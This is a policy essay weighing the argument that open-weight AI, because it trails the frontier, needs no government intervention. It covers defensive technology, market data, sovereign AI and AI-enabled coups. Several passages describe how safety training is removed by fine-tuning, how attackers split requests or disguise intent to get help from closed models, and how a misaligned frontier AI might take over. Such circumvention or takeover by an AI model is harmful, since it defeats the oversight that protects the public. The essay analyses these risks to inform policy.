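# Does open or decentralised AI that trails the frontier need government intervention?

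## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Meta and OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have all released such models. The most capable models have mostly been closed, which means that users can reach them only through the developer's own service. Open models have so far matched each level of capability some months later. Some people argue that this delay makes it unnecessary for governments to restrict open AI, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before criminals or hostile states can download anything as strong. Critics reply that the delay is too short for some defences and that nobody can take back a published model.

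Much of the disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because writers often mean different things by "open" AI and "intervention".

### Weights, and who holds them

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. The weights store what the model has learned. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file of weights costs almost nothing, but running the model can still be expensive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), so only those who own or can rent the necessary hardware can run it.

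People often call such releases "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with code that others may read, change and share. Most AI releases include the weights but not the training data or training code, so users can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no agreement on whether ordinary open-source licences can govern weights, and leading developers still write their own licences. Those licences may do little to restrict use. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence, and conclude that access to the weights matters more for governance than the legal terms do.

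Openness also comes in degrees, which Bengio and colleagues arrange on a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the model. The next steps are access through an app, access through an interface to which a customer's own software sends requests, and permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the customer's examples. After that, the developer makes the weights downloadable and may also release data and code, with or without limits on use. The step to downloadable weights matters most to a government worried about misuse, because until then the developer can monitor what users do, refuse them access, or switch the model off.

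People use "decentralised AI" in two senses. The first is AI whose weights are public, so that no single owner controls it, even if one company trained the model in one data centre. The second is AI that many separate owners trained together on computers that exchange results over the internet, which is called decentralised training. A model can fit either sense without the other, because a group that trains a model together need not publish its weights. The difference matters to regulators because they can identify and approach a company that plans to publish weights, but may find nobody to approach in a scattered group of trainers.

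### The frontier, the lag and distillation

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date, and the lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open model matching it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) measures a model's lag as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high on a common set of tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the gap on its *Open-weight models* page, which gives an average lag since January 2026 of four months in general capability and six to seven months in cyber capability.

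The lag is the longest head start that defenders can get from it. It begins when a closed model reaches the level, but defenders gain nothing until the developer lets them use the model. If the developer sells access to everyone on the first day, attackers get the model that day too, though with safeguards and monitoring by the developer. This is why there is interest in defender-first access, which means giving selected defenders a model before attackers or the public can use an equivalent one.

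Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, affects how long the lag lasts. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had joined by August, describes distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models, and says the law should target only unlawful extraction from closed models.

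### What changes once the weights are public

Once a model is published, users don't need the developer's permission to run it on their own machines, study it for flaws, or fine-tune it for purposes the developer never considered, such as a minority language or medical note-taking. Running it locally also means sensitive data can stay on those machines. Bengio and colleagues count these as substantial benefits, especially for people who couldn't afford to train such a model themselves.

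The same freedom extends to the safeguards. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests, and can also filter inputs and outputs and watch for suspicious accounts. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded model does not include them. It does include the trained refusals, but these are stored in the same numbers as the rest of the model, and a user can undo them by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of such changes as minimal. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through changes that looked harmless and that standard tests often missed.

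Developers have looked for protections that still work after someone downloads a model. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems the most promising, since it leaves less dangerous knowledge in the model for anyone to unlock. Bengio and colleagues report that this can work ten times better against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. It remains uncertain how well any of these protections would work against real attackers.

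Releasing an open model is also irreversible. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which does hinder casual users, but a motivated person can find the file elsewhere or may already have it on disk. If the model has a flaw, its publisher can release a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it, whereas a company can fix a closed model for every user at once.

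A government that delays a harmless release loses the benefits of the months in between but can still allow it later, whereas it cannot undo a dangerous release once it has permitted one. For this reason, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of release policies, includes a one-time penalty for open-weight release, separate from the continuing harm from misuse.

Whether an irreversible release is dangerous depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. If a model of about the same strength is already widely available, releasing another adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues describe this test as one reasonable approach, but warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights and use the model without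 the developer's monitoring, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind up to December 2025.

### The argument, step by step

Scott Alexander makes nearly the whole argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), and the signatories of the open letter make parts of it. The steps of the argument follow in order, each with what a critic could deny.

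1. Open AI trails the frontier and will go on trailing it. A critic could deny that a lag which has held for a few years tells us much about the next few.
2. Defenders can use frontier AI during the delay. A critic could deny that the people who run hospitals, power grids and old software will get access in time, or do anything with it if they do.
3. The resulting defences are good enough. A critic could deny this for particular fields, above all biology, where an attack may stay far quicker than the defence against it.
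4. Decentralisation is valuable in itself, because people own the AI they rely on and power does not collect in a few companies. A critic could deny that owning a weaker model disperses much power.
5. So the state need not intervene. A critic could accept everything above and still deny this, since the defences in step 3 may exist only if the state pays for them or requires them.

The safety case needs all of the first three steps to hold. Step 4 affects how good defence has to be to count as "good enough", not whether it works. Somebody who thinks that open weights decide whether people end up as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", in Alexander's words, will accept more damage for their sake than somebody who thinks they mainly offer cheaper software.

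The list omits a further condition, that the leading models are on the defenders' side. Alexander states it for the danger of AI systems that turn against people. He writes that if the closed models are aligned (if they pursue the aims their makers intended) and the open ones are not, the closed models would have months to warn us. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers the opposite case, in which the most capable systems are misaligned and the defenders' AI is six months behind. He fears that the defenders would lose. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag tolerable, because building the physical means of a takeover would take years. Whoever is right, the open models' lag does not protect people from a dangerous frontier model.

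Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, questioned the word "can" in step 2. If defensive AI always stays ahead, he asked in that discussion, why had nobody already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had induced? One example does not settle much, but it helps distinguish the claim that defenders have the means to prepare from the claim that somebody has the money and motive to do it.

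Someone can want open AI left alone without accepting the argument. Alexander himself doubts that open weights will last. He opposes spending political effort on an early ban because he expects governments to react quickly once misuse causes a first, limited harm, which is a prediction more about politics than about defence. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* treats the lag as a harm because it leaves users dependent on a handful of firms, and calls for openness by default at the frontier. On that view, step 1 describes a problem to fix, and a defender of open AI cannot rely on a head start.

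### What "intervention" can mean

Step 5 is the vaguest of the five, because "intervention" covers measures that have little in common:

- paying for defences, such as software repair, disease detection or air filtration, which need not restrict any model;
- requiring disclosure, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 did in 2023 with its reporting requirements for advanced developers, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025;
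- testing before release, to learn whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or could escape human control;
- licensing, in the sense of official permission to publish or obtain weights (the licence that comes with a download is a private contract and a different thing);
- controlling chips, which acts on who can train a powerful model and leaves alone what they do with it afterwards;
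- banning models, whether by forbidding publication of the weights or by forbidding people to use them.

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered several of the heavier measures. Its *Policy Approaches* lists prohibitions on wide distribution, export controls, and licences for firms that receive weights. NTIA recommended none of them for the time being. Instead, it wanted the government to collect evidence on open models and keep the capacity to respond quickly. This position falls between restricting openness and simply promoting it.

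Most people in the present dispute reject a ban and want something else from the list. Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He thinks that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would miss the people who worry him, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He does want chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. A writer for the Atlantic Council would use laws against credential fraud and the theft of trade secrets, limits on chips, and the government's freedom to decline to buy a product. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026)

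 adds legal liability for companies that distribute open-weight models commercially, on the ground that closing access alone pushes the problem into places where it is harder to see. Even the signatories of the open letter, who oppose "premature restrictions", ask the government to widen access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. Someone who says "no intervention" may therefore mean only "no ban".

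The categories overlap. The Just Security article rejects a ban on Chinese models but suggests that market access for any model could depend on passing safety tests, which would amount to a ban on models that fail. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the general point in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law cannot let everyone publish any open model they like and also deal with catastrophic risk. Supporters of testing who also promise that open release will stay free have to explain what happens when a model fails.

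Whether to regulate frontier companies is a separate question, and a government can answer it differently. Mowshowitz says one bill puts expensive requirements on closed frontier laboratories and, in practice, none on open models. An article in Tech Policy Press criticises a similar split in the US government's nominally voluntary review of frontier models. It disputes that Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 should exempt that model from the testing that Muse Spark 1.1 went through. The five-step argument partly supports the split, because if dangers appear at the frontier first, testing there gives defenders the warning they rely on. But a rule that slows only closed companies also shortens the lag between frontier and open models, which leaves defenders less time to act on the warning.

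## The case for relying on defence instead of controlling open models

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, has probably made the fullest case for strengthening society's defences instead of restricting open models. He introduced it in his late 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* and later discussed it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He calls his position d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defence, decentralisation and democracy. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that protect them, provided these don't give more power to a central authority.

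Buterin's reasons are political as well as technical. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he argues that free and decentralised societies do well where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who may then stay in charge permanently. He therefore expects better defences to provide both safety and dispersed power, without trading one for the other.

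### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts defensive technology into physical, biological, cyber and information defence. His physical examples include solar panels and batteries, which let a town keep its electricity when it loses access to the grid or to fuel deliveries.

For biological defence, he relies on combining several partial measures. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) responds to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI releases engineered viruses and kills nearly everyone. He guesses that filtering, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Immediately telling infected people to quarantine might cut it by a factor of three, and even a crude boost to the airways' immune defences might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied, these give a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The figures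 are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone.

Buterin makes a bolder claim about cyber defence. He expects AI to end up favouring the defender, because a developer can run the same flaw-finding AI on a program before releasing it and leave the attacker nothing to find. He also counts on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code does what it should, and on sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it can't affect the rest of the machine. He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts. Many security professionals assume that attackers will always find some flaw, and that the best anyone can do is repair flaws quickly. He also grants that if only an attacker had the flaw-finding AI, it would do a lot of damage in the short term, so his prediction depends on defenders having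 it too.

Information defence deals with deception, where people may not agree on who the attacker is. One of Buterin's examples is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. He would also give each person an AI that runs on their own device and works only for them. A Taiwanese app, Message Checker, already scans messages on the user's phone for scams and rumours. This part of the programme needs open models, because a company could monitor, alter or withdraw a person's AI unless that person can hold its weights.

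These defences don't depend on knowing who has which model. An air filter removes a virus whether it came from an animal, a laboratory accident or someone who made it with a downloaded AI model, and a repaired program resists attacks from both teenagers and foreign intelligence services. Controls on open weights work only against people who would otherwise use them, and they fail once a single copy gets out. Buterin also prefers protecting potential victims to hunting down attackers.

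### Why Buterin distrusts control by a few

His main objection to central control is that the institutions in control may themselves be the source of the danger. In the case of Covid, he thinks that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, though nobody has established this, and he criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. With AI he worries most about armed forces, since a government that passes safety rules will by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. If he is right, a ban on open weights would leave the strongest systems with those militaries and companies.

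In nine polls across several platforms in 2023, Buterin asked his followers whether they would prefer one company, government or international body to have advanced AI ten years before anyone else, or a ten-year delay for everybody. A majority chose the delay in every poll. The samples were small, and a blockchain developer's followers are not a cross-section of the public. The delay they chose would also require a great deal of government intervention.

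In his 2025 essay *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin writes that many opponents of open weights think defence is hopeless, and that well-meaning people must therefore reach superintelligence first. He replies that defence is hopeless only if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. If the second-best AI is nearly as good as the best, he argues, its owners can use it to install filters, check code and detect manipulation.

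Buterin wants the followers to stay close behind the leading AI, which is hard to reconcile with the argument from the lag, since that argument needs closed models to stay well ahead. The two positions concern different attackers. A long lag helps against a criminal with a downloaded model, but if the threat comes from the leading AI or whoever controls it, a long lag leaves everyone else to defend themselves with something much weaker. The same lag applies in both cases, so an advocate of defence has to decide which attacker is more worrying.

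Buterin's list of defences may also be of little use against a superintelligence. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post about the essay objected that such a system would probably choose a method better than any that people could foresee. Buterin doesn't claim that people would win cleanly, but he thinks a good chance of partial failure could deter an AI that already held a strong position and had something to lose. That seems plausible for only some AIs, and he calls his own arguments speculative. The objection is much weaker for human criminals using a model that trails the frontier, since they will mostly try things that defenders have seen before.

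### What he would let governments do

Buterin is open to government action. The criticism of his 2023 essay that he found most compelling came from people working on AI safety. They said the defences he proposed might be fine given half a century, but human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. So in *d/acc* he asks which rules he would support if the risk were high and time were short.

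His first answer is legal liability, which lets people sue for the harm an AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what a model does. Some users are anonymous or have no money, so he would extend liability to developers and to companies that offer AI as a service. He concedes that this may not work well for open models, but thinks the problem is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed. This reply relies on open models trailing the frontier, and it only partly succeeds because a model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous. His more original suggestion is to hold the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A power company would then have a strong reason to secure its systems whatever model the attacker used, but it might also have to pay damages for an attack in which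 it was a victim.

If liability turned out to be too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Manufacturers would build a secure chip into industrial AI hardware but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all provided fresh digital signatures every week. The signatures would work for every device, so the signatories could not keep one country's computers running while shutting down the rest. He chose this design to stop armies from obtaining exemptions.

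Such a limit would also affect open models, although it is not aimed at them. People would keep the weights they had downloaded, but anyone who needed rented industrial hardware to run a very large model would lose access to that hardware. Small models would still run on laptops. Buterin calls liability and the computing limit stopgaps, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. They are meant to buy time for building defences.

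He also supports rules that make AI laboratories more transparent, and a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He rejected the complaint that SB 1047, a failed California bill on AI safety, threatened open source, since the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train (or $10 million to fine-tune). He objected instead that such thresholds go out of date quickly. DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for a reported $6 million.

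Funding is the weakest part of the programme. Clean air and secure shared software benefit everyone, including people who pay nothing, so companies have little reason to supply enough of them. Buterin knows this, but he distrusts central planning and has spent years looking for ways to fund such work without it. One is quadratic funding, which tops up donations in a way that favours projects with many small donors. He reports the common criticism that it becomes a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. If these mechanisms stay small, a society that relies on defence will probably need the state to fund its defences.

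### The industry letter of July 2026

The case for open models gained much larger backers in July 2026, when Microsoft organised an open letter. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, lists Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation among the signatories, and says OpenAI was added later. He read the letter as an attempt to prevent the US government from restricting open weights on safety grounds. Google, Meta and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also signed. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive published a separate position three days after the letter's date. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers of prominent open models, are not among the signatories either.

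Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, so all three benefit from there being many open models. The letter's claims about safety may still be right, but the number of signatories is weak evidence for them.

The signatories admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond with two claims about security. The first is that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, to simulate, detect and respond to attacks. This claim seems weaker where a defender, such as a bank, can buy access to a closed model stronger than any open one. An open model may still be the best one available to some defenders, because a provider that refuses to write attack code for criminals may also refuse a security team that wants to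 test its own network, and some organisations can't send sensitive data to another company. The claim therefore supports letting defenders have capable models, but it supports giving the same models to everybody only if there is no good way to tell defenders from attackers.

The signatories' second claim is that a few closed models are single points of failure. If thousands of companies depend on one provider, a break-in, hidden flaw or policy change there affects them all at once. With open weights, outsiders can look for flaws, and users can keep a model running whatever its developer does. The signatories compare this with open-source software, which many people inspect and improve. The comparison works better for finding problems than for fixing them, because a programmer can read and correct a faulty line of code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. If most users chose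 the same open model, they would also share its flaws. Using a variety of models reduces that risk, and open release encourages variety but does not guarantee it.

The letter does not base its case on open models trailing the frontier. Its signatories want many developers at the frontier and would presumably be glad to see open models catch up. They also want safeguards tied to harms that have already occurred, which is sensible when the first harm is small enough to learn from, but not when it could be a pandemic.

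### Marginal risk, and what the lag adds

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues supplied a more careful way to argue for openness in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They hold that an analyst should judge a release by its marginal risk. Listing the terrible things that someone could attempt with an open model proves little if they could attempt the same things with a search engine. The framework has six steps:

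1. Say exactly who might do what, and how.
2. Estimate how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Their answers differed by field. In a preliminary analysis, they judged that open models then added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use AI too. For sexual images made of real people without their consent, they found that open models added considerable risk and that the plausible defences were difficult. For biological weapons and cyberattacks more generally, they concluded that existing research was too limited to measure the marginal risk. That lack of evidence does not show that open models are safe, and models have become far more capable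 since 2024.

The lag appears to strengthen this argument considerably. Suppose a closed model learns to find a certain class of software flaw in January and an open model matches it in July, which is close to Epoch AI's average lag for cyber capability. By then, software companies have had six months to look for those flaws with the closed model, and some attackers have used it as well. The open release therefore adds less risk in July than it would have in January.

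But this works only if the closed model is a substitute, meaning that it gives a person roughly the capability that a withheld model would have given. It is a substitute for ordinary customers, but not for people whom the provider refuses to serve. A criminal who asks a closed model in January for help breaking into a hospital's network may be blocked by a filter and lose his account the same day. He then gets the capability only in July, from the open release.

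A fair baseline for judging a new open model is what an attacker could already do with the best earlier open model and whatever help they can trick out of a closed one. Deception may get them a lot of help, since they can disguise their purpose, split the job into innocent-looking requests or use a stolen account. A closed model with weak safeguards is therefore nearly a substitute for an open one. Strong safeguards prevent that substitution, so every improvement in them makes the next open release riskier by comparison.

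The lag therefore matters more to the framework's third and fifth steps, which concern defences, than to its second. It gives defenders time, and if they use it well, the open release may do little harm. But the lag doesn't show that dangerous people already had the capability, so the first open model to reach a dangerous level deserves the most scrutiny, even if closed models passed that level months before.

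### Where defenders of openness disagree

Buterin disagrees with some other supporters of open AI, including effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement founded by the physicist Guillaume Verdon that wants technology in general to advance faster. Buterin shares much of its enthusiasm and its dislike of concentrated power, but he thinks that spreading capabilities without favouring defence leaves two problems unsolved. If attack is easier than defence, a decentralised world remains vulnerable to catastrophe or to a strongman who promises protection. And even if no human group comes to dominate, AIs might dominate humans. A movement committed to general acceleration also has little reason to support chips that could halt most of the world's large computers.

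He is not confident that competition will keep AI decentralised either. In 2023 he cited his experience with Ethereum, whose developers had to work deliberately to stop any one program or operator from dominating the network. He feared that a self-improving AI could pull ahead of its rivals so quickly that nothing would restore the balance.

The industry letter disagrees with Buterin on several of these points. Its signatories present open weights as a way for the United States to lead in AI, while Buterin thinks that the urge to race China increases the danger. He does not think that pushing the frontier forward is good just because it is done openly. The signatories would wait for demonstrated harm before adding protections, but he would build an emergency brake in advance and hope never to use it. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss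 a more recent name for his goal, "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act.

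## What decentralisation is worth

Buterin and the signatories of the industry letter want AI that no single company or government controls. They and others hope it will bring three benefits. Free models may hold down prices and let customers leave a supplier. People may adapt them to their own languages, laws and values. If many people have capable AI, a small group may find it harder to use AI to escape the checks that normally restrain the powerful. A model that trails the frontier could be good enough for the first two purposes but too weak for the third.

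### Prices and the freedom to switch

Any company with suitable servers can run a published model and sell access to it. These hosts don't have to recover the cost of training, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The owner of a closed model can then charge extra only for what the free one lacks, such as greater ability or better support.

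Open models also make it harder to lock customers in, because nobody can raise the price of a model they have already downloaded. Oversea-Chinese Banking, a large Singapore bank, had built about 30 internal tools on open models by 2025, according to the Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*. It used Google's Gemma to summarise documents, Alibaba's Qwen to help write code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends, and it could switch when a better model came out.

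The savings can be large. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated why American firms use Chinese open models. As Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports, they found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. (A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word, and providers charge by the token.)

Most public figures on usage come from gateways such as OpenRouter, which pass a customer's requests to whichever model the customer picks. The researchers Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025 and found that closed models took close to 80 per cent of tokens and nearly 96 per cent of revenue, according to MIT Sloan. In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle writes that closed models did this even though they cost six times as much as open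 models on average.

Open models have become much more widely used since then. Uren reports that in August 2026 they received 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter, most of them for Chinese models. The web-hosting company Vercel, which runs a gateway for business software, also publishes figures on spending, most recently in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

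| Gateway and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 (MIT Sloan) | about 20% | about 4% |
| Vercel, April 2026 (Vercel) | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 (Vercel) | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 (Vercel) | 36% | 8.6% |
| OpenRouter, American requests, August 2026 (Uren) | 60% | not reported |

These figures are only a rough guide to the whole market. People who use a gateway are unusually willing to change models, and OpenRouter handled only about 1 per cent of the world's spending on running models in 2025. Vercel values every request at list price and counts just four open-weight developers. But gateways miss the models that companies run on their own machines, so the true share of open models could be higher.

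It is less clear that free models have forced the leading closed developers to cut prices. Vercel's customers paid 13.6 per cent less per token in July than in June because they moved work to cheaper models, some of them closed. If they had kept using the same mix of models, the average price would have stayed about flat. Over the same month, Anthropic's average price rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times everyone else's, partly because an expensive model returned to the market. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending.

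*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found a similar division, with closed models used for valuable work and open models for cheap work in bulk. Models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. That comparison can't separate price from quality, since many cheap models are also weak, but it suggests that customers with difficult work don't switch models over price alone.

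Competition has probably lowered the price of older capabilities. Access to a model about as good as GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens three years ago and now costs $0.40, according to Carey in *Mozilla Report*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open AI, attributes most of the drop to open releases. Better chips and more efficient models would have lowered the price anyway, and nobody seems to have worked out how much each factor contributed.

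### Who pays for the next model

Cheap copies are good for customers, but they may discourage investors from paying for the next frontier model. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, made this objection on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. In a post that cloudmagazin (2026) reproduced, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter spending on the data centres and chips that AI needs.

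Research and training can take more than half of a leading laboratory's computing costs, according to Palladium, and a firm that hosts somebody else's open model pays for neither. Ball wrote in June, in a passage that Willison reproduced, that laboratories earn their money in the few months after a release, before the model falls behind the frontier and competition cuts into their margins. A shorter lag between frontier and open models would leave laboratories even less time to recover their costs.

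Ball expected this to end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as "digital public infrastructure" because private investors no longer would. He considered this dystopian, according to The AI Daily Brief. So he was arguing that leaving open models alone would eventually lead to much more government involvement. He works for OpenAI, which sells closed models, though it also joined the industry letter in favour of open weights a few days later.

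Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, an American research centre, replied within a week in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). He argues that public goods need not come from the state, and that open-source software is the standard example of one that private parties supply. Linux copied many functions of Windows and macOS without ending investment in computing. Companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it, and made their money from data, distribution and applications. A firm may profit by making one product free if that raises demand for another it sells.

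Stout also argues that Ball can't claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open models will destroy the investment needed to reach it. If customers keep paying for frontier models, free ones are little threat to them, and any customers who switch have decided that the extra ability isn't worth the price.

The second half of this reply is too hasty. An invention can be worth far more than it cost and still lose money for its inventor, if imitators take the customers before the inventor has recovered the cost. Governments grant patents for this reason. The Linux comparison doesn't remove the problem, because Linux grew through many contributions that individual companies could afford, while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone can sell it. Giving models away makes more sense for a company that sells chips or cloud computing than for one whose only product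 is the model.

On the evidence so far, though, Stout is closer to the truth. Anthropic took more than 60 per cent of the spending on Vercel's gateway in every month measured, even as open models more than tripled their share of tokens. The figures that favour Ball are more recent. Open models more than doubled their share of spending in July, almost entirely because of Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. These two cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models and do some of the long, complicated jobs that closed models used to dominate. One month on one gateway is weak evidence, but if the shift continued for a year, investors would have reason to worry.

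The outcome also affects the safety argument, because its first step depends on someone continuing to pay to stay ahead of the open models. If investors stopped, the frontier would advance more slowly, which might give defenders more time overall. But open developers would also catch up, and defenders would lose their head start.

### Languages, values and national independence

A government may want an AI model of its own even when renting one is cheaper. In June 2026, American export controls briefly cut off two of Anthropic's models worldwide. *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), a commentary in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, concludes that hospitals, banks and armed forces can't rely solely on a service that another country can end overnight.

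Few countries can afford to train a competitive model from scratch, so most adapt somebody else's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. It lists 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's authors. CNAS (2026) found in August that most of the model projects that disclose their base model have fine-tuned a foreign open-weight one. Three-fifths of those foreign models are American. Meta's Llama is the most common, followed by France's Mistral and Google's Gemma, tied for second.

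Ukraine chose Gemma for its national language model. Its case for openness, published by the Tony Blair Institute, is that a state needs to see inside the AI it uses in defence, health care and government. Open weights let officials test a model privately and for as long as they like, but the weights don't reveal the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face, found that developers had become less open about their training data. In 2025, models with only their weights open overtook fully open-source ones for the first time.

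Private developers adapt models on a much larger scale. By August 2025 they had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen, according to AI Frontiers. Many of these may have had hardly any users, so the counts are better evidence that adaptation is easy than that it is useful. A useful model for a small language also requires text in that language. Only one in five of the governments in the CNAS index supports a project with an explicit data component, which suggests that many have so far paid more attention to models than to training data.

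A model's values are harder to change than its language. A ministry can train a model to answer politely in Ukrainian and still miss behaviour left over from the original developer's training. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. The House committees warned that ordinary security checks might miss problems in Chinese models. Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system, and he is right, but a government that adapts a foreign model has to accept the risk without having chosen how the developer trained it.

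### Many users, few suppliers

Open weights can spread the use of AI while very few developers produce it. The four open-weight developers that Vercel counts (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) are all Chinese. The strongest open models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping publicly presented open-source AI as something China provides to the world.

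Users don't always know whose model they are using. Rakuten AI 3.0, which received money from the Japanese government's AI programme, was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026. People who looked through its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A second government-funded Japanese model and Singapore's flagship, Sea-Lion, were built on Qwen. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open models uncritically, it would only replace one dependency with another.

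These dependencies differ, however, because an American company can switch off a closed model tomorrow, whereas a Chinese company can only stop publishing new open ones. A model already on a Japanese server would still work, though within a year or two it might be far behind. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes another risk, that China gives the weights away to sell the technology around them, as Huawei did with telephone networks. Customers would then depend on the supplier for much more than the model.

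A user's own government can also disrupt the supply. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It then told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The committees saw no American open model that could compete at the same price and performance.

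Several people who want more suppliers therefore want the state to help create them. The committees propose a national programme with public computing power for American open models. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting leading laboratories cooperate on security without breaching antitrust law if they publish capable open models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations. Both proposals conflict with the conclusion that governments need not intervene.

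### How exclusive control could help someone seize power

The most serious argument for dispersing AI is that a small group with sole control of the strongest systems could use them to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) sets out this argument. Anyone who wants to overturn an election or ignore the courts ordinarily needs the help of many soldiers, officials and technicians, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would make their help unnecessary.

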